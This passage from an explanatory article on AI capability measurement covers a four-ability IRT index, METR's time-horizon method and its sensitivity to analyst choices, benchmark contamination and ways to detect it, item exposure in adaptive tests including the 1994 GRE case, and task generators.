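Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the four abilities, a₁ to a₄ show how much each one matters for the benchmark, c is the benchmark's guessing floor and d is its difficulty. The formula adds the abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks) and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

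The four-dimensional version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version did. Part of that gain must come from the human test-takers, whom one dimension fits badly, so the result is weaker evidence that an index of AI models alone needs four dimensions.

The data were also too sparse to determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, or about six scores per test-taker, so many combinations of abilities and weights fit the results equally well. For example, one analysis could use mathematics and programming as two of the abilities, while another could use their average and the difference between them, and both would predict the same scores. Repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities.

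To get one answer, the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists in every ability, and they treated each new model in a family as more likely to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four abilities. However, the second assumption makes the four-dimensional version weaker evidence of progress, because it partly assumes progress from the start. Epoch AI's own index can serve as evidence of progress because it ignores release dates.

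Even then, the runs differed in how they placed AI models relative to people. Six of the ten placed the best models above the average person in fluid intelligence, and four placed them below. In agentic capabilities, the majority placed the best models just at the level of a skilled generalist, while the minority placed them close to passing every human group. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so any claim from this analysis that AI has overtaken people in a particular ability depends on which group of runs one accepts.

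The scores of today's models on the dimension for older tests come mostly from the assumptions, because nobody had run the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly on any model released after mid-2024. Testing the newest models on those benchmarks would only partly fix this, because these models would probably score close to 100%. Models of intermediate strength link old and new tests better, since they can pass some items and fail others on both.

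## Human working time as a scale of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Scores in human working time have a meaning outside the test data, unlike an index score such as 174. A model's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR estimated this horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and a little over 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

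### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR's suite has since grown to 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

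METR measures a task's length by timing software engineers, typically over about four attempts, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. For the 29% of tasks with no usable times, METR relies on an expert's estimate (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times.

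METR gives a model's chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t)).

Here h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter IRT formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. The slope belongs to the AI model, though, and not to the task. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate p:

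t = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 70% on three-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. The rate reaches 80% only for tasks of about 70 minutes or less. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore be expected to fail some tasks much shorter than 12 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model works, which isn't part of the calculation.

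Tasks in one family resemble each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a margin of error, METR resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

### What the outside unit buys, and what it assumes

A task that took engineers 20 hours has a place on METR's scale before any model attempts it, whereas ordinary IRT can't place an item that no model has solved. So in principle, METR can extend the scale upwards by adding longer tasks. METR also fits each model separately, so a new release doesn't change the scores of older models. Refitting the Epoch Capabilities Index can change them.

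This depends on human time being a good guide to what AI models find hard. In its announcement of the 2025 paper, METR says human time strongly predicts whether models succeed on its software and reasoning tasks. METR's explanation is that models struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Long tasks need more actions, which gives a model more chances to go wrong.

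Human working time is less closely related to AI success on some other kinds of task. METR found little correlation between the two on questions about videos, and another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian recount. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, warns that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the kind of task. A five-hour horizon in software is therefore not evidence of a five-hour horizon in another field.

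### How the suite ran out of long tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took people eight hours or more. Using it, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268. In January 2026 METR released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

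The table shows how some of the estimates changed. All figures are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

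METR's old and new task suites both measure time horizons in minutes of human work, but the same models got different scores on each, so a shared unit isn't enough to make two tests comparable. Older models scored lower on the new suite and newer models scored higher, which made progress look faster. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

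METR also switched to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. On identical tasks, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes after the switch, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. Both changes are well within the intervals, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software.

Within a few weeks, the new suite could no longer measure new models precisely. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and called the benchmark nearly saturated (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). At one doubling every 131 days, progress from the lower end of that interval to the upper end would take about 16 months.

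The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because the suite has nearly 200 tasks shorter than eight hours but none longer than 30 hours. If a resample omits a few of the long tasks that the model failed, the remaining tasks give little evidence of where its success rate drops below half. METR later called values above 16 hours unreliable. It added its last point to the chart, for Claude Mythos, in May.

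The same thing happened to a separate set of tasks that measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of these tasks, and estimates the model's time horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour.

### The cost of longer tasks

Adding longer tasks is a simple remedy in principle, but people must first complete them to establish how long they take. If four engineers each complete a 30-hour task, that takes three working weeks in total. Fifty such tasks would take about three working years, even if nobody failed. According to a comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, collecting the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years.

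METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The scale is weakest for long tasks, which matter most for new models, because there are fewer of them and their times are less reliable.

### How far the analyst's choices move the result

METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026, by Alexander Barry, followed the discovery that the fitting program mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then tried other reasonable changes to the analysis. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon is closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

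| Analysis by Barry | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values are within the published interval, but they are also all below the headline figure of 12 hours, which suggests that figure was too high.

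#### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but real models occasionally fail them. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks where the curve gives 99.9%, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to give those failures a higher probability. The flatter curve falls below 50% at a longer task length.

This can raise a model's horizon when it fails short tasks. When Barry replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. Among the alternatives Barry tested, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure of about 8 hours.

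The choice of curve matters even more away from the 50% point. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* compares the logistic curve with exponential decay, in which each extra minute of human work lowers the chance of success by the same proportion. On the paper's problems, the two curves gave similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But if both curves put a model's 50% horizon at 12 hours, exponential decay gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 6% success rate on 48-hour tasks, while the logistic curve gives 1.2 hours and 30%.

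#### A handful of public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6, and on another from 25% to 100%.

Such a jump on public tasks could indicate contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did well on other program-optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench. Barry therefore suspects that the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, but the 12-hour figure depends on five tasks under either explanation.

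#### Noise in the human times

Engineers work at very different speeds. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates come within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6, but most long tasks have only an expert estimate.

With noise of this kind, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, just as the highest scorers in an exam have usually had some luck. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer work than it really did.

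Barry tried to undo this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating backwards to times without noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table. The extrapolation is shaky, and Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. As a simpler check, he capped task times at 8 hours, which reduced the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

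METR averages only successful human attempts, but an engineer who gives up after ten hours also provides evidence that a task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took failed attempts into account, and this correction, by contrast, raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

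The estimated rate of progress is much more reliable. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

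### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible curve, f, which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others but never falls. In their fuller version, the difficulty of a task for AI is

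difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + the task's own deviation.

The last two terms let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The chance of success then follows a Rasch formula, with the same slope for every AI model.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, tasks that take people ten times as long are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

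A horizon in the flat stretch is also unstable. Success rates there hardly change with task length, so a slight shift in a model's results can move the 50% point a long way. This may partly explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions changed so much between METR's suites.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by predicting results on task families held back from the fit. Their predictions were better than those of a logistic fit with one shared slope on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The re-analysis is therefore more informative about progress in the GPT-4 era than about today's leading models.

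It also shows that repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, a model would pass all its attempts at a task or fail all of them in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data this happened in 83%, so running a model eight times on one task is a poor substitute for testing it on eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated both an ability and a time horizon for each AI model. When they rescaled the abilities to METR's axis, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons they had estimated themselves. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

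Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which also makes "80% success" ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, writes that the phrase could mean a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for their length, or on tasks picked at random from all those of that length. Random picks include some unusually hard tasks, so the two definitions give different horizons. Moss considers METR's figure closer to the first.

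The flat stretch suggests that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If a 100-hour project consists of many separate short jobs, it may be little harder for AI than a 20-hour one, and a small gain in ability would then produce a large increase in horizons. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the same objection to every existing measure of AI, arguing that equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in ability. This objection weakens any claim that ability is growing exponentially, but not the claim that the measured horizon is doubling.

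### The update of November 2026

METR extended the scale on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers publicly available models and abilities that could speed up AI research. According to its full title, these abilities also "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

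A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the previous suite, so the new figure depends heavily on estimated task lengths. If the estimates for the long tasks were all double the true lengths, the true horizon would be closer to 20 hours. At the current rate of progress, models would cover that difference in less than four months.

Longer tasks don't help with work that a program can't check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links models' weakness on such work to training: reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

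A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear test of success and not to a researcher's whole job.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large even in everyday technical work. Naam compared horizons on METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-scale horizons were extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of curve is unlikely to explain most of it, because it changed 80% horizons by only about a factor of two in Barry's analysis.

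Tasks that are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length could account for much more. Suppose 15% of real requests fail whatever the model does, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or a necessary file is missing. The model then has to complete 94% of the feasible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. With the 12-hour horizon and slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, its 80% horizon falls from about 70 minutes to 7, but its 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6.

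## Leaked questions and contaminated scores

Every scale described so far assumes that models work out their answers during the test. A model that already knows some of the answers gets an inflated result, whether evaluators report it as a percentage, an ability estimate or a time horizon. This can happen in four ways. The model's training data may have included the exact test item or a paraphrase of it. Its developer may have trained it on many items of the same type, none of them from the test. Or the model may find the answer by searching the web during the test.

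Suppose a model can solve a share p of the items unaided and knows the answers to a random share L of them. Its expected score is

p + L(1 − p).

If half of the items have leaked and models answer all of those correctly, models that would otherwise score 70% and 80% score 85% and 90%. Both scores move towards the ceiling and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5, so the benchmark looks closer to saturation than it is. If only 5% of the items had leaked, the gap would still be 9.5 points.

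Leaks also distort comparisons between years. Suppose last year's best model solved 60% of a test made of equally difficult Rasch items, and this year's model is no better. If 30% of the items have leaked and the new model answers all of those correctly, it will score 72%, which would look like a gain of 0.54 units on the Rasch scale.

### From exact copies to answers found online

Exact copies of test questions are common in the web text that developers use for training. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large public collection and classed 27.7% of MMLU's questions and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge's as contaminated.

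How much contamination raises a model's score depends on how many copies of the test were in its training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at about 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, so the contaminated models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of 100 probably doesn't apply to commercial models.

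Later in training, fewer copies are enough to raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on clean examples alone with fine-tuning it on a mixture that also contains three copies of six benchmarks. The mixture raised the model's average score on those benchmarks from 42.5% to 53.3%.

Some recent models can recite most of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) and let them keep writing after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in the original. When the researchers counted every recited item as wrong,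 the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last.

That penalty overestimates inflation, because the model could surely have solved some of the recited problems unaided. Its GSM8K score, for instance, falls from 91% to 17%. The matching rule, however, underestimates leakage, so a low recitation rate is poor evidence that a test is clean. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, but the model recited only 6% of it, presumably because the reference programs are written differently and the rule requires an exact match.

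Paraphrases are harder to filter out, since developers mostly look for overlapping strings of text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

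The same study shows that practising a type of question can raise a model's scores on questions it has never seen. The researchers split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, in half and trained Olmo 3 on paraphrases of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On TrueDetective, a related test, accuracy stayed at about 28%. This suggests that the model had learned to answer MuSR questions rather than to reason better, but TrueDetective is a weak control because 28% is so close to chance.

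In a more realistic experiment, paraphrases of MuSR items replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than clean versions trained only on ordinary examples. But for Olmo 3, more than half of the gap came from the clean version getting worse late in training.

Whether this kind of practice invalidates a score depends on how far the benefit extends beyond the practised test. Practice on paraphrases of MBPP problems also raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Practice on paraphrases of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gave no clear benefit even on ZebraLogic.

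Web search can expose a model to test answers that were not in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the searches of AI research agents on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished pages that only identify the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

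It answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it had found a page with the answer but no separate page with only the question, and 84.4% when it had found only pages identifying the benchmark. If leaks raised accuracy by that difference on every leaked question, they would add about 3 points to the overall score. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores by at most 4% on any of their benchmarks. Both estimates assume that questions with leaked answers are as hard as those without.

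### How adaptive tests overuse their best items

Adaptive testing shows each test-taker fewer questions, but it can make leaks more likely because it keeps choosing the same ones. When difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, a question with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1, so the program uses the weaker question only after it has run out of better ones of similar difficulty. Test-takers also start from the same ability estimate, so they all get the same first question.

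An item's exposure is the share of test-takers who see it. If a test gives each person 30 items from a bank of 600, the average exposure is 5%. But if the test only ever uses 100 of those items, their average exposure is 30%, the same as if the bank held only 100.

*Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993) discusses two remedies. One is to pick at random from the few most informative items, as the adaptive system ATLAS does with its top five. The other, by Sympson and Hetter, sets an explicit limit on exposure:

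1. The test's designers choose a limit r, such as 20% of test-takers.
2. They give each item a release probability k, initially 1, and simulate many adaptive tests.
3. For each item, they record the share of simulated tests in which the program selected it, s. If s is above r, they set k to r/s. Otherwise k stays at 1 or returns to it.
4. They repeat the simulation with the new values, because holding back popular items makes the program select others more often. They stop when no item's exposure exceeds r by more than a small margin.
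5. In the real test, the program selects the most informative item and then releases it with probability k. If it holds the item back, it sets that item aside for this test-taker and tries the next most informative one.

The simplest example of the procedure is a test that asks one question, chosen from three items, A, B and C. Everyone starts at the same ability, where A provides 1.00 units of information, B 0.56 and C 0.36. The limit r is 40%.

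| Simulation | A: selected / given | B: selected / given | C: selected / given | New release probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | A: 0.40 |
| 2 | 100% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 0% / 0% | A: 0.40, B: 0.67 |
| 3 | 100% / 40% | 60% / 40% | 20% / 20% | no change |

In the second simulation, B goes over the limit because the program gives B whenever it withholds A. By the third, all three items are within the limit. Keeping them there makes the test less precise, since the average information from the question falls from 1.00 to 0.70, but a longer test can make up for that. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* describes a newer procedure that imposes similar limits without the preliminary simulations and uses almost the whole bank.

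The Sympson-Hetter limit applies to all test-takers together, so an item can stay within it even if most of the strongest test-takers see it. If a tenth of test-takers are very able and all of them get the same hard item, its overall exposure is only 10%. This is a serious weakness for testing AI models, because the hardest items are the ones that separate the leading models.

Developers can also test a model repeatedly and record every question. If the exposure limit is 20%, a developer that runs ten independent tests has an 89% chance of seeing any given item that is used at that limit. Exposure control slows leaks among people who each take a test once, but it protects much less against a developer that stores its logs.

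### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for American graduate schools, became the best-known case of overexposed questions. Its maker, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), introduced an adaptive version in November 1993 and soon offered it almost every day. ETS used a single pool of questions until September 1994 and a second pool for the next three months, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court depositions and was published by FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests. A year before the launch, two ETS test developers had warned that groups might memorise parts of the pool and combine what they remembered.

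In late 1994 Kaplan, a company that coaches applicants, sent about 20 employees to take the computerised graduate school test once each and remember whatever they could. Kaplan told ETS that together they had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS suspended the test for the last week of December to introduce new security measures. Its president, Nancy Cole, said, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions." She also said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised.

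ETS promised more item pools and hundreds of extra questions, but at first it denied that the old pools had been too small. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) quotes an official saying there was "no chance" that students could have cheated by memorising earlier questions. Cole later conceded in her deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a subsequent test-taker a substantial advantage.

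ETS had meanwhile sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to copy questions again. The judge nevertheless found that Kaplan had proved its main point, that some questions came up often enough to make cheating possible.

A real leak came to light in 2002, when ETS found that test-takers had posted GRE questions and answers on Chinese and Korean websites. Of the 40 places ETS compared, only China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea showed a significant rise in average verbal scores, according to CBS News. Government Technology reports that quantitative and analytical scores did not rise as sharply. A general improvement in education is unlikely to have produced this pattern. ETS went back to paper tests in all four places.

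ETS then planned to give up adaptive testing. Everyone worldwide would answer the same questions at the same time, and ETS would use each question only once, Times Higher Education reported. ETS dropped the plan because it could not guarantee a place for everyone who wanted to take the test, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education.

The eventual solution was to adapt the test by section, and Wendler (2014) records the decision to adopt this multistage design in *A Chronology of the Development of the Verbal and Quantitative Measures*. Test-takers first complete one section, and their result determines the difficulty of the next. ETS can therefore assemble sections in advance and control how often each question appears, instead of leaving that to a program that chooses one question at a time. Adapting only once matches questions to ability less precisely, but Robin and Steffen (2014),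 in *Test Design for the GRE revised General Test*, found that the quality of the test had been maintained.

ETS says its goals for the revision included better security, simpler score comparisons and a friendlier test, so cheating was not the only reason for the new design. The shorter GRE in use today still adapts by section, according to ETS's *General Test Enhancement FAQs for Score Users*.

### Rewriting a benchmark to measure the leak

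Researchers can find out how much familiarity has inflated a score by writing a new test that matches the old one and comparing a model's results on both. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems with a similar number of steps and answers of similar size.

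GSM1k closely matched GSM8K in two tests with human volunteers. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new test was no harder for people.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that a model could also have adapted to GSM8K's style, or that GSM1k might be harder in some way that the matching missed. The affected models had not merely memorised answers, since Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

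Newer evidence suggests that familiarity now matters more on hard tests. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to change the numbers, names or wording of existing problems while keeping the calculation, then tested 16 models on both the original and new versions. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a set of problems that are at least as hard but less widely circulated.

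| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change (points) | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME drops to familiarity, because the same method barely changed scores on Beyond-AIME and scores fell twice as much on the older AIME problems. That is reasonable, but the two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, and the study's error margins reflect variation between models, not between problems. Competition setters also choose numbers that work out neatly, so new numbers may make a problem harder. Zhang and colleagues timed people on both versions of their problems, but Cheng and colleagues did not. Cheng and colleagues suggest a better test, which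 is to compare the drop on older problems with the drop on problems published after all the models had finished training.

### Detecting leaks from the answers

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can look for answers that don't fit its estimated ability. A model with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of solving a Rasch item with a difficulty of 2. Its chance of solving at least six out of ten such items is about 1 in 2,500, so if it does, the items may have leaked. The model may also just be unusually good at that topic, so this pattern is a reason to investigate.

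Testing models on a reworded version of each item is a stronger check, because the topic stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* treats a leaked question as an anchor item that has drifted for only some models. It takes a model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the paraphrases, then subtracts the same difference for a clean model. The second subtraction corrects for some paraphrases being harder for every model. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

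The researchers tested this measure on models with known contamination. It estimated score inflation at 18.7 points for models that others had deliberately trained on the test questions, and at −1.2 points, effectively zero, for models trained only on legitimate practice questions. It did not detect contamination in models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but those models' scores on the paraphrases and on entirely new items differed by 33 points.

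Among 47 public models, the median inflation was zero and the largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. But the baseline was Llama 2, so the measure can't detect contamination that Llama 2 shares. The audit's reassuring conclusion about rankings is also based on models from 2024 and earlier. Among the newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested, GLM-4.6 fell from joint fourth place to twelfth on the fresh AIME 2024 problems, though noise from such a small test may explain part of the fall.

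Agents can reveal that a test has leaked by following rules they weren't given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't mention them. Harmony textbooks list standard vocal ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But while solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be false positives.

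### What a private test set can protect

Keeping questions secret is the most direct defence against exact copies, paraphrases and answers on the web. The deliberate leaks described above raised scores by roughly 10 to 20 points, so preventing leaks is worth considerable effort. However, one study of 60 benchmarks found no link between keeping questions private and saturation.

Test questions become harder to keep secret once they are used, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, relying on their belief that companies don't normally train on such data. They also held back a few finished problems that they never sent to anyone. If a model did much worse on these than on the rest, that would suggest a leak.

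Such a reserve has to be fairly large. For a model that scores about 80% on 1,205 used questions, a 10-point drop on 50 reserve questions is only 1.7 standard errors, while the same drop on 200 is 3.3. The reserve also loses its value once evaluators send it to the developers whose models they want to check.

Private questions are also harder for outsiders to correct. Independent reviewers could find the grading errors in GSM8K because its questions and answers were public. Zhang and colleagues compromised by promising to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%. Publishing it at that point would do little harm, because the test would no longer separate strong models.

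Keeping test questions secret does not stop a developer from training a model on the same type of question. Once a few examples or a description are public, a developer can produce thousands of similar questions, and the MuSR experiment shows that training on them can add 20 points on items the model has never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If the gain on the main benchmark comes only from practice on its question type, the second score should not rise.

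## Tasks produced by a generator

Writing new questions by hand is slow, and each set is useful only until its answers leak. A generator is a program that produces new task instances on demand, so evaluators can replace every question before each test with almost no effort. Most generators also have a setting that makes the tasks harder. In principle, a generator can protect a test from leaked answers and let evaluators raise its difficulty without limit.

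### How a generator works

*RLVE* (2025), a set of generators for training language models, includes a simple one that produces sorting problems. The generator inserts a list of random numbers into a question template. A whole-number difficulty setting with no upper limit controls the length of the list. A second program checks whether the model's answer is correct.

The program derives all its random choices from a number called the random seed. The same seed and settings always reproduce the same instance, so evaluators can keep their seeds secret during the test and publish them afterward to let others repeat it. In games and other interactive tasks, a simulator replaces the template. It creates a level from the seed and responds to the model's moves.

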